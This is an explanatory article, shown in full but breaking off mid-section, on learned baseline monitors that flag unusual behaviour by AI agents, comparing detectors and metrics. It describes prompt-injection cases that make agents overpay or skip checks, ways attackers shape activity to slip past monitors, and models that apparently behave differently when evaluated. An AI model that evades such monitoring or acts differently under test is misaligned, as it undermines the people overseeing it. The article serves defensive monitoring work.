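# Learned baseline monitors for deployed AI systems

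## What a baseline monitor is and where the idea comes from

A learned baseline monitor is software that monitors a deployed AI system, builds a statistical description of its usual behaviour, and raises an alert when the system departs from that description. The description is called the baseline, or normal profile. The monitored system is often an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by calling tools such as a search engine, an email account or a company database.

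The technique comes from an older field, anomaly detection. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines this as finding patterns in data that do not conform to expected behaviour. Banks apply it to card transactions, engineers to spacecraft sensors, and security teams to computer networks. Most of the methods also apply to AI agents, though agents are less regular than much of what the methods were developed for.

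### A refund agent and its monitor

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent handles refund requests. It has four tools, for looking up orders, opening the refund policy, issuing refunds and replying to customers. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent looks up the order, reads the policy, refunds $35 and replies. Each session is one continuous piece of work from the request to the final answer, and the agent handles about 10,000 a month.

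For each session, the monitor stores a trace, the ordered record of the request, the tool calls, their arguments, the results and the times. From a few weeks of traces it learns the baseline: the agent opens the policy before nearly every refund, most sessions take four to six tool calls, and 99 in 100 refunds are for less than $200. Each new session then gets an anomaly score, which measures how far it is from that baseline. In one session, the agent refunds $900 without opening the policy. The score exceeds the threshold the shop set for alerts, so the monitor raises one.

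Someone at the shop now has to read the trace. The agent may have followed hidden instructions in the customer's message, or the shop may have recalled a faulty television that morning and told the agent to refund every buyer without further checks. If the recall explains the session, the staff add the new pattern to the baseline so that the next forty television refunds don't each raise an alert. If the agent followed hidden instructions, they keep the trace out of the baseline. The cycle of recording, learning, scoring, comparing, alerting, investigating and updating then repeats.

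A threshold is optional. Chandola and colleagues note that an analyst can also rank observations by score and read the top few. This suits an organization that can spare one person for half an hour a day.

### Rules, judges and baselines

The shop could watch its agent in other ways. The simplest is a written rule, such as "block any refund larger than the price of the order". Rules take little effort to set up and are easy to explain, but they work only on faults that somebody has already thought of. In computer security, such rules are called signatures, and Gates and Taylor (2006) point out in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* that a malicious activity has to exist before anyone can write a signature for it.

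The shop could also have a second language model read each trace and give a verdict, an approach practitioners call LLM-as-a-judge. A judge can understand meaning, so it can notice that the complaint is about a cracked kettle and the order was for shoes. But every verdict requires another model call, and the judge relies on either someone's instructions about what counts as wrong or its own general idea of it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report that workshop participants were unsure how to combine such judges with human reviewers, who are hard to supply at scale.

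A learned baseline is trained on examples of ordinary work, which the shop has in abundance, and needs no example or description of the fault. Chandola and colleagues call this semisupervised detection because the training data carry labels only for the normal class. They give spacecraft as a case where few other methods would work, because a fault could mean an accident and nobody has a representative collection of accidents to learn from. However, an alert from a baseline monitor indicates only that something is unusual, and a person or another program has to work out the explanation. The shop can run a rule, a judge and a baseline side by side.

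### The assumption underneath

Baseline monitoring assumes that harmful behaviour is unusual and that unusual behaviour is worth investigating. Gates and Taylor distinguish the claim that attacks are anomalous from the claim that anomalous activity is malicious. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

Harmful activity can look normal to a baseline monitor. Suppose a fraudster requests a $30 refund for a parcel that did arrive, and the agent looks up the order, reads the policy and pays. The trace matches thousands of honest ones. Attackers can also deliberately make an attack look normal. Gates and Taylor cite work by Tan and colleagues, who examined how intruders could find a detector's blind spots and then alter an attack until it fell inside them. If fraud was already happening during the weeks when the monitor learned, the baseline includes it.

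Unusual behaviour can be harmless, as with the television recall, a new product line or a customer who writes in Welsh. What counts as harmful also varies from place to place. In Gates and Taylor's example, a military site may treat any peer-to-peer file sharing as malicious, while a university would consider it normal. The same detector, with the same settings, will then seem accurate at one site and prone to false alarms at another.

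They also distinguish "rare" from "anomalous", and the refund agent shows why the difference matters. If somebody finds a phrase that makes the agent overpay and posts it on a forum, a fifth of all sessions might use it within days. A monitor that learned its baseline before the post can still flag those sessions because they deviate from earlier ones, while a monitor that only looks for outliers among today's sessions may well miss them because they are now too common to stand out.

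Gates and Taylor aimed their criticism at network traffic. They allowed that the assumption was perhaps correct in 1987, when the concern was intrusion into a single computer, but argued that it broke down in highly variable networks. By that reasoning, the assumption is less likely to hold as normal behaviour becomes more varied. A refund agent with four tools is therefore a fairly favourable case, much more so than a general assistant that both writes code and books flights.

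### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Chandola and colleagues sort anomalies into three kinds, and the refund agent can produce all of them.

The $900 refund is a point anomaly, a single observation that stands out from all the rest. Most research up to 2009 dealt with point anomalies, which are the easiest kind to detect.

A $40 refund is a contextual anomaly if the customer only asked when a parcel would arrive. The amount and the tool are ordinary, but the refund is odd given the request. To detect it, a monitor has to treat some of its data as context (here, what the customer wanted) and the rest as behaviour to judge within that context. Whoever sets up the monitor has to choose which data to treat as context. If the traces leave out the customer's message, no statistical method can identify this refund as anomalous.

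Thirty refunds of $45 in one night, all to the same bank card, form a collective anomaly. Each refund looks normal on its own, so a monitor that scores sessions one at a time will pass all thirty. Collective anomalies arise only where observations are related, so they matter for agents, whose traces are sequences of actions. Chandola and colleagues' survey omits the methods for finding them because those methods differ so much from the ones for other anomalies. Chandola and colleagues also observe that in most applications the interesting anomalies are complex, while most algorithms address simple ones.

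### Counting hits and false alarms

Judging how well a monitor works requires counts. Suppose the shop later checks every session from one month by hand and finds the following (the numbers are invented).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal session | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

- **Prevalence**, or the base rate, is the share of all sessions that are real problems: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
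- **Recall**, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real problems that the monitor flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of normal sessions that the monitor flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are real problems: 90 of 189, or about 48%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single row of the table. Precision uses counts from both rows, so it falls as problems become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. When problems are rare enough, most of an accurate detector's alerts can be false.

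All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. If the shop lowers it, recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random problem session scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

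If the monitor's only scores are "alert" and "no alert", the table is enough to calculate its AUROC. For one problem session and one normal session drawn at random, the problem session scores higher with probability 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The two tie with probability 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.108. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.891 + 0.054 = 0.945. This calculation doesn't use prevalence, so the same AUROC is compatible with a precision of 48% or 5%.

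Detection and false-alarm rates also depend on the unit being counted. Gates and Taylor discuss a network detector with a 99% detection rate and a 4% false-alarm rate on one set of data, and 99.9% and 14% on another. They complain that a reader cannot tell whether these are percentages of packets or sessions. For the refund agent, a 1% false-positive rate per session means 99 false alerts a month. If the monitor instead scores every tool call, at five calls a session, the same rate means roughly 500. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues more generally that, because the definition of an anomaly varies fundamentally between domains, an evaluation should measure what matters in the scenario at hand.

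### From user profiles to AI agents

Dorothy Denning published the founding paper, which presents a model for detecting intrusions, in 1987. She hypothesised, as Gates and Taylor quote her, that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". Her model builds statistical profiles of expected behaviour from audit records, a computer's log of what each user did. It compares new records with the matching profile, reports anomalies and keeps the profile updated. The refund agent's monitor follows the same cycle, but watches an AI agent instead of computer users. Denning thought that choosing a suitable statistical model and profile could keep false alarms under control. Nineteen years later, Gates and Taylor found that researchers often published false-alarm rates with little discussion of how to reduce them.

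In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead of people. They recorded only the order of system calls made by privileged processes, which run with full rights over a Unix machine. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. Privileged processes can do a lot of damage, and their range of behaviour is limited and fairly stable over time.

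For each call, the method records in a database which calls have followed it one step later, two steps later, and so on up to a fixed distance. The score of a new run is the share of its call pairs that the database doesn't contain at the same distance. If every normal session of the refund agent looks up the order, opens the policy, issues the refund and sends the reply, in that order, then a session that skips the policy contains three pairs. The refund comes one step after the lookup instead of two, and the reply comes two steps after the lookup instead of three, so neither pair is in the database. Only the reply directly after the refund matches, so two of the three pairs are mismatches and the score is 67%.

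For sendmail, the Unix program that delivers email, Forrest and colleagues built the database from 112 artificial messages that produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database contained only about 1,500 entries, which they estimated was about 0.00005% of all possible patterns. The method works because normal use produces so few of the possible patterns. If it produced all of them, nothing could count as abnormal. When they compared other programs with the sendmail database, roughly 5 to 32% of pairs mismatched.

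The successful attacks on sendmail scored lower, between 0.3% and 5.3% with a window of eleven calls. An innocent misconfiguration, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, scored 2.3%, higher than two of the attack traces. So no threshold on this score could flag every attack without also flagging the loop. Even this early data included behavior that was anomalous but not malicious. The researchers set no threshold and measured no false-positive rate on real mail. They also ignored the arguments of each call, so the same method applied to the refund agent would not distinguish a $9 refund from a $900 one. They expected to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account.

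Fraud detection developed similarly, with a usage profile for each card or phone account. Security vendors later sold the combination as user and entity behaviour analytics, where "entity" covers servers, devices and the accounts that software uses. An AI agent has its own account, permissions and log, so it fits this scheme fairly easily.

It fits less well in one respect. Forrest and colleagues expected stable profiles because the code of most programs is static and makes its system calls at fixed places, whereas a language model chooses its next tool afresh each time. This variability is also a large part of NIST's case for monitoring AI systems after release. Rao and colleagues argue that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings and cannot reproduce the range of interactions in real use. Because outputs are typically non-deterministic, a system may also behave differently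 on identical input. The refund agent can reject a dubious claim in fifty test runs and then approve the same claim from a real customer. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests.

The case for monitoring is strong, I would have to say stronger than the case for any particular monitor.

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They collected practitioners' views but did not test any tools. Participants said the field still lacks, among other things, baselines and the "deviation thresholds" that should trigger a review. Some did not know which AI systems their staff were using, and a monitor cannot learn the behavior of an agent that isn't connected to it. Others said the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear.

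## Learning a normal profile from an agent's actions

A monitor can learn only from what the trace contains. Besides the tool calls and their arguments, results and times, many systems log the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes).

### From fields to features

Statistical methods need numbers, so a monitor converts each trace into features, which are properties it can count or measure. For the cracked kettle, the features might look like this (the token count and times are invented).

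| Field | Feature | Kettle session | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names | Number of calls, share of each tool | 4 calls, one to each tool | Five refunds in one session |
| Order of calls | Pairs of consecutive tools | Lookup, policy, refund, reply | A refund before the policy |
| Arguments | Refund amount | $35 | A $900 refund |
| Results | Length or meaning of the returned text | A short order record | Hidden instructions in an order note |
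| Tokens | Total per session | 3,000 | An agent stuck in a loop |
| Times | Seconds between calls, hour of day | 4 seconds, 2 p.m. | A burst of refunds at 3 a.m. |

Every feature discards something. Tool counts lose the order of the calls, and pairs of tools lose the amounts.

New tools are a problem for all of these features. If the shop adds a fifth tool that issues store credit, the monitor has no history of its use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures the problem with tool coverage, the share of tool calls in new traces that use a tool seen in the normal training traces. If 2,000 of next month's 50,000 calls go to the store-credit tool, coverage is 96%. One of the paper's tests holds out a whole domain and all its tools, so coverage is zero.

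*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared two sets of features on sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark for agents. One set was metadata (the tool's name, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of the response), and the other was embeddings of the arguments and responses. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same kind of classifier reached an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata and 0.89 with embeddings.

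The gap partly reflects the attacks. About 82% of them altered both the arguments and the responses, which can leave the choice of tools unchanged. But an attack that makes the refund agent skip the policy would show up in the metadata. Zavrak also trained the classifier on labelled attacks, so the scores indicate how much information the fields hold, and a baseline that learns only from normal traces may extract less of it. The normal sessions came from eight language models, while the attacks all targeted one, glm-4-flash, so the classifier might have learned to recognise that model's usual behaviour.

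Scores also depend on how researchers split the data. When Zavrak allowed the same tasks to appear in both training and test data, the metadata score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Each task uses its own small set of tools, so the classifier could recognise the task instead of the attack.

Another weakness of text-based features is that they can depend partly on who is talking to the agent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers, and measured how far the text of each run lay from the average of successful runs. This distance reached an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o wrote the customers' messages, but only 0.547, close to chance, when a smaller open model wrote them. A shop whose customers change over the year could see a similar effect.

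### What tool-call logs can show on their own

A monitor often has no access to the agent's instructions or reasoning, because the company that runs the agent keeps them confidential. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a detector that uses only tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools logs the order of the calls and each tool's input and output.

One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, passes the patient's keywords to a tool that recommends departments, and then gets a checklist from each department. The detector doesn't have access to the conversation, but the log includes the keywords as tool arguments, which is enough to show that the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

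This works less well for the refund agent. Its gateway log would hold the order number and the amount, but it would include the customer's complaint only if the agent passed it to a tool. So the $40 refund to someone who only asked when a parcel would arrive would look normal. The shop could easily fix this by adding a required "reason" argument to the refund tool, although a manipulated agent could then supply a false reason.

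### A proposed common format

Each agent framework logs its actions differently, which makes it hard for one monitor to learn from several frameworks. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. AEBA is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Individuals can submit Internet-Drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of CyberSecAI, is the only author, and the IETF's record lists no publication stream for the draft. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

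In AEBA, every action is recorded as a signed event. The event contains the agent, the system it runs on, the time, a type, a category such as "tool" or "payment", and the details. The draft's example is a payment call, with the tool's name, the recipient, the amount and currency, a duration of 142 milliseconds and the outcome "allowed". Each event also has a sequence number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous event, so a gap in the log is visible.

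The draft requires two baselines for each agent. One follows recent behaviour, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and the other changes slowly, with a recommended window of 90 days. A minimal baseline covers the rate of events, the mix of categories, the number of different tools, the cost per task, how concentrated payments are among recipients, the agent's peer groups and, where relevant, its working hours. A program gives each new event a score from 0 to 1 by combining four comparisons, which concern the event rate, the category, the choice of tool and the behaviour of similar agents. Whoever builds the monitor chooses the weights.

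Sharif illustrates this with a hypothetical shop agent that averages eight events a minute and usually makes payments of around $40, 95% of them through one payment service. Malicious instructions make it attempt 15 payments of $5,000 in 30 seconds, through a rarely used service and to a new recipient. The alert is based on the service, the recipient, the rate and the sudden predominance of payments, but not on their size, which the minimal baseline has no field for. That baseline also leaves out the order of calls, so it would miss a single refund issued before the policy check. AEBA permits extra fields and separate rules for sequences, and a shop would need both. The draft reports no tests of how well any of this detects problems.

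### Bands on single metrics

The simplest profile is a normal range for each metric, such as the refund agent's four to six calls a session. The monitor flags any value outside its range. Staff can understand these alerts immediately, and a few weeks of data are enough to set the ranges.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how well simple metrics detect silent failures, runs in which the agent doesn't achieve its goal but reports no error. Across 660 runs, the number of steps alone reached an AUROC of 0.716, and the length of the transcript alone reached 0.640. Those scores are respectable for features that ignore what the agent did, and any more complicated detector should beat them.

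However, the scores varied by task. Transcript length scored 0.740 for the airline agent, which tended to work longer before giving up. It scored 0.456 for the retail agent, slightly worse than chance, because that agent's failing runs were a little shorter. An alert for long transcripts would therefore help the airline but mislead the retailer. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that each domain needs its own fit.

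False alarms add up when each metric has its own band. If a monitor has 20 independent metrics and each band covers 99% of normal sessions, about 18% of normal sessions will fall outside at least one band (1 − 0.99^20). Separate bands also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a $150 refund to a customer who registered five minutes ago.

### Transition probabilities

A transition model also accounts for the order of actions. For each tool, the monitor counts how often each tool came next in past sessions and divides by the total. If the refund agent opened the policy after 8,000 of 10,000 order lookups, the probability of that transition is 0.80.

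To score a session, the monitor converts each probability p into a surprise, −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. An event with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and less probable events have higher values. The session's score is the mean surprise of its transitions. Here are two sessions with invented probabilities.

| Normal session | p | Surprise | Odd session | p | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
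| Start → lookup | 0.95 | 0.05 | Start → lookup | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lookup → policy | 0.80 | 0.22 | Lookup → refund | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Policy → refund | 0.50 | 0.69 | Refund → policy | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Refund → reply | 0.90 | 0.11 | Policy → refund | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Mean** | | **0.27** | **Mean** | | **3.64** |

The odd session, in which the agent pays before it opens the policy and then pays again, scores more than 13 times as high as the normal one. If the transition from lookup to refund had never occurred before, its estimated probability would be zero and its surprise infinite, so designers usually assign a small probability, such as 0.001, to unseen transitions.

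Averaging surprise over a long session can hide a few very unusual calls. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls, of which 38 have the normal mean surprise of 0.27 and two have a surprise of 6.91. The session's mean is only about 0.6. A harmless session in which every step is an even choice between two tools would have a higher mean, 0.69.

The monitor could instead score a session by its most surprising step, whose surprise stays at 6.91 however long the session is. Naagarajan and Streif score runs this way, though in their comparison it was not the best rule on most datasets. One reason may be that long normal sessions have more chances to contain something rare. In an example from *CENTRY* (2026), an AI system that answers questions about drug interactions responds cautiously 96% of the time and gives confident answers without sources 4% of the time. An unsourced confident answer has a surprise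 of 3.22, above the example's threshold of 2.50. If those percentages describe normal behaviour and the answers are independent, about 80% of normal sessions with 40 answers would contain at least one alert. As a compromise, the monitor could average surprise over short stretches of a session and keep the highest average.

A transition model also judges each step only by the tool used just before it. If the agent opens the policy, looks up the order again and then pays the refund, the last step seems as suspicious as a refund with no policy check at all. The model also ignores amounts, unless the designer splits the refund tool into, say, "small refund" and "large refund".

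The model's states can be risk levels instead of tools. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses five levels, from "safe" to "violated", and estimates the probabilities of moving between them from 2,375 steps in 285 traces. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13% chance of moving to "violated" at its next step. These probabilities make it possible to estimate a session's future risk, but estimating them requires traces labeled by risk level, which an operator with only ordinary traces doesn't have.

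### Isolation forests and one-class classifiers

Other methods treat each session as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, so they can detect unusual combinations of feature values that per-feature bands miss.

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at a random cut-off on a randomly chosen feature until every point is alone. It repeats this process many times, and the average number of splits needed to isolate a point gives its anomaly score. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits. The $150 refund to a five-minute-old account would be alone after a few splits because it has hardly any neighbours.

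A one-class classifier learns a boundary around the normal points and flags whatever falls outside. A common version is the one-class support vector machine (SVM). Another, support vector data description (SVDD), fits the smallest sphere that encloses most of the normal data. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) reports scores of 96% and 89% for SVDD on features extracted from agent traces. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) applies one-class learning to individual steps to find where a run went wrong. Roboticists had already trained such models on normal executions to flag faulty ones.

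These methods can only work as well as their features allow. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a trace and gave the result to standard detectors. Advani tested them on 1,000 normal and 836 anomalous traces and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The isolation forest scored 0.53 and the one-class SVM 0.55.

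A detector that flagged every trace would have done better, with a recall of 1, a precision of 836/1,836 (0.46) and an F1 of about 0.63. Advani attributes the poor result to averaging, which dilutes the anomalous steps until the trace resembles a valid one. The 40-call session showed the same weakness. Isolation forests may still be useful for agents, since Advani didn't give them counts, amounts or transition scores.

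### Autoencoders and Trajectory Guard

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a trace into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the trace from that list. The pair is trained only on normal traces, so it becomes good at rebuilding them. When a trace has an unfamiliar structure, the rebuilt version differs more from the original. This difference, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score.

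A powerful autoencoder may miss anomalies because it reconstructs them well too, and a weak one may wrongly flag long normal traces because it reconstructs them badly. In Advani's test, the standard detector with the best F1 score, 0.69, was a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution. It also worked from averaged embeddings.

Trajectory Guard preserves the order of an agent's steps. Its encoder is a recurrent network that reads a trace one step at a time and represents the whole trace as 128 numbers. A separate network represents the task as another 128 numbers. The detector can then check whether the trace is coherent and whether it suits the task.

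Advani trained it on 5,752 normal traces from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The model learns which sequences are plausible by minimizing the reconstruction loss, which is the squared difference between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. The contrastive loss compares each task with its own trace and with the traces of other tasks in the same training batch. It is roughly max(0, distance to own trace − distance to other trace + 1), so it falls to zero once the task is closer to its own trace than to the other by a margin of 1.

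On validation data, combining the two losses gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive loss alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction loss alone. The contrastive loss may help less at a shop like the one with the refund agent, where traces are so alike that another customer's trace would often fit a request equally well. Training would still push that trace and the request apart.

The results cover accuracy and speed. F1 and recall for the synthetic anomalies combine both collections.

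| Detector | F1, synthetic | Recall, synthetic | Recall, RAS-Eval attacks | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 32 ms (161 ms without a GPU) |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp as judge | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 892 ms |
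| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.57 | – | – |
| One-class SVM | 0.55 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.70 | – | under 1 ms |

Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. It was 17 to 27 times faster than the language-model judges and about as accurate as the better ones. Speed matters if the monitor has to check a plan before the agent acts. But three of the judges ran through an online service, so their times may include network delays. Models stronger than these judges also now exist.

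Advani had GPT-5 create the synthetic anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into each normal trace, such as a call that closes the music app in the middle of a music request. These errors may be easier to detect than real ones, and Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity. The insertions also make traces longer. Naagarajan and Streif found that step count alone can separate many failures, but Advani reports no comparison with this baseline, so some of the score could come from length. Advani chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data that included GPT-5's anomalies, so a team with no examples of faults would have to set it another way.

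Two external datasets contained anomalies that GPT-5 did not write. Trajectory Guard detected 86% of 3,802 attacked traces from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 logs of multi-agent failures from Who&When. Neither dataset included normal traces, so these figures don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on both.

The synthetic test did include normal traces. The precision and recall for each collection imply that Trajectory Guard wrongly flagged roughly 50 of 1,000 normal traces. At that rate, the shop would get about 500 false alerts a month from its 9,900 normal sessions.

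Trajectory Guard also does worse on long traces, with an F1 of 0.96 for traces of two to five steps and 0.87 for those of 11 or more. The encoder compresses every trace into 128 numbers, whether it has three steps or thirty, so the model reconstructs long valid traces poorly and precision falls. This would have little effect on the refund agent, which usually takes four to six steps. A coding agent that takes a hundred steps is far beyond the lengths for which Advani reports results.

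### Graph and contrastive encoders

A list of steps doesn't show where an agent got the information it used. When the refund agent refunds an order, for example, the order number should come from an earlier lookup. Zavrak represents this with a graph in which each tool call is a node. One kind of link connects consecutive calls, and another connects two calls when part of one's response reappears in the other's arguments. A refund with an order number that appears in no earlier response would lack the second kind of link.

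A graph neural network then encodes the session by combining each node's information with that of its neighbours. Zavrak tested a way to pre-train such an encoder on normal sessions alone. The program makes two altered copies of each session's graph, randomly hiding 20% of the features and removing 20% of the links. Training makes the encodings of copies from the same session more similar and those from different sessions less similar, so the encoder learns which details identify a session.

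The pre-trained encoder did not detect anything on its own. Zavrak then trained it on labelled attacks, and the pre-training didn't reliably reduce the number of labels needed. The graphs didn't help much either. The best graph network reached an AUROC of 0.917, while classifiers built from decision trees reached 0.975 using averages of the embeddings. In Naagarajan and Streif's comparison, a detector that looked for graph patterns that were rare in successful runs scored 0.619, while counting steps scored 0.716.

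Averaged embeddings did badly in Advani's test and very well in Zavrak's. Labels are a likely reason. A classifier that has seen attacks can learn which small differences matter, while a detector trained only on normal traces measures distance in every direction, including those in which tasks vary harmlessly. The datasets and measures also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a team that has confirmed a few dozen real attacks would probably do well to train a classifier on them and run it alongside the baseline.

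### Learned rules

TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, learns rules that a person can read. It first accounts for the different orders in which an agent can do the same task. For example, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might go to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. The program works out from past traces that the two departments belong to the same level of the workflow. It then splits the trace into two execution units, one for each department, and both include the shared steps before the split. As a result, new combinations of familiar units no longer seem anomalous.

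Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. It merges rules that share a sequence of tools, so knee pain and arm pain share one rule. For the refund agent, a rule might be that an order lookup and a damaged item under the policy lead to a refund of no more than the price.

A new trace has to pass two checks. The first is a plain comparison to confirm that every unit has occurred before. If they all have, a language model compares the details with the conditions in the rules. The instructions are lenient, in that one similar item in each group of conditions is enough and the model is told to ignore extra items that don't affect the main behaviour. If a customer reports a cracked kettle and the lookup shows that the shop has already refunded it, the trace could still pass because the crack matches a condition.

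Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests. For each agent they collected 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained new sequences, and the other half used familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. Without the learned rules, the same model scored 0.850 and 0.842. With Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller model, TraceAegis scored 0.814 and 0.739. For the purchasing agent, most of the gap between the two models came from anomalies with wrong content. TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with either model, but it caught 130 of the 150 wrong-content anomalies with DeepSeek-V3 and only 64 with Gemma. For agents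 like these, the order of actions is therefore fairly easy to check, while checking their content still depends on the quality of the model.

The execution units mattered more than the written conditions. F1 for the hospital agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the units, because the rules mixed several departments together, but only to 0.908 without the conditions.

TraceAegis's published precision, recall and accuracy for the hospital agent are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces, and imply about 10 false alarms, or about 3% of the normal traces. That agent follows a fixed workflow. An agent that improvises would produce more sequences that had never occurred before, and TraceAegis automatically flags each of those.

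The team also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for security flaws. Internal testers planted instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before it had finished checking. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 altered sequences (94%). This is encouraging because the system was in production and the altered steps contained no obviously malicious text. Liu and colleagues do not report the number of false alarms in this test.

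### Coarse action codes

Transition models need a lot of data when an agent has many tools. With 50 tools, there are 2,500 possible sequences of two calls and more than six million sequences of four. One remedy is to group the tools. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, reduces everything an agent does to four codes: X for exploring, E for executing, P for planning and V for verifying. Reading a new file is X, changing it is E, and reading it again afterwards is V. A program assigns these three codes by fixed rules, but it can't identify planning from tool calls, so the agent's own language model labels those steps.

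The reduction makes it possible to count patterns. Deng estimates how many traces a reliable analysis needs at each length if each pattern must occur at least 20 times.

| Steps in the pattern | Possible patterns | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | about 300 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1,500 |
| 4 | 256 | about 5,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 50,000 |

With 10,000 sessions a month, the shop could study four-step patterns after about two weeks, but it would lose most of the information it cares about. The normal refund session of lookup, policy, refund and reply becomes X-X-E-E. A session in which the agent looks up two orders and refunds both without opening the policy gets the same code.

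Deng analysed 347 traces from DunCrew, a general-purpose agent that runs on a user's own device. After an executing step, the agent verified its work only 2.1% of the time. A baseline can learn only frequent behaviour, so one learned from these traces would treat unchecked work as normal, even though it is arguably poor practice.

The profile was also specific to that agent. Deng coded 2,000 public traces from SWE-agent, which repairs software, and found that it verified after 54% of edits in tasks it solved and 28% in tasks it didn't. It had no planning steps, because its design requires a command at every turn. A baseline learned from DunCrew would therefore flag hundreds of ordinary SWE-agent sessions.

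Only one three-step pattern, plan-explore-plan, was associated with significantly more failures. Seven of the 42 tasks that contained it failed, a success rate of 83.3% compared with 92.5% overall. With 64 possible patterns, a few should look significant by chance.

Deng turned such findings into rules that add a warning to the agent's instructions, for example after 12 exploring steps in a row. After the rules went live, the success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3% and average token use fell by 44%. These figures compare consecutive periods in one system, so the improvement may reflect a change in the tasks. The reported session lengths also conflict, because sessions averaged 22.2 steps before the change and 14.0 after it, but reportedly only 8.7 across the whole dataset.

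The codes have so far worked poorly for anomaly detection. Deng's best detector, which used eight features of each coded sequence, reached an F1 of 0.17. Flagging all 347 tasks, 26 of which had failed, would have scored about 0.14.

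## Judging an action against the task and the agent's role

A profile built from past actions compares each new action with the agent's habits, regardless of what the user has asked for. This matters little for the refund agent, because nearly every session has the same purpose, but people use a general office assistant for thousands of purposes. Suppose the assistant sends an email in 30% of its steps and deletes a calendar in one step out of 2,000. Deleting last year's project calendar is rare but correct if the user asked for it. If a user only asks who is coming to a meeting, emailing the guest list to a stranger is wrong, even though the assistant often sends email.

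### From frequency to fit

A frequency baseline estimates p(a), the probability of action a across all past steps. A transition model estimates p(aₜ | aₜ₋₁), which adds the previous tool. To judge whether an action fits, the monitor needs

p(aₜ | g, r, hₜ)

where g is the task, r is the agent's role and hₜ is the steps so far with their results. The anomaly score can still be the surprise, −ln p. With invented probabilities, the two office examples swap places.

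| Action | p over all tasks | Surprise | p for this task | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the calendar, as asked | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Email a stranger after a question about guests | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

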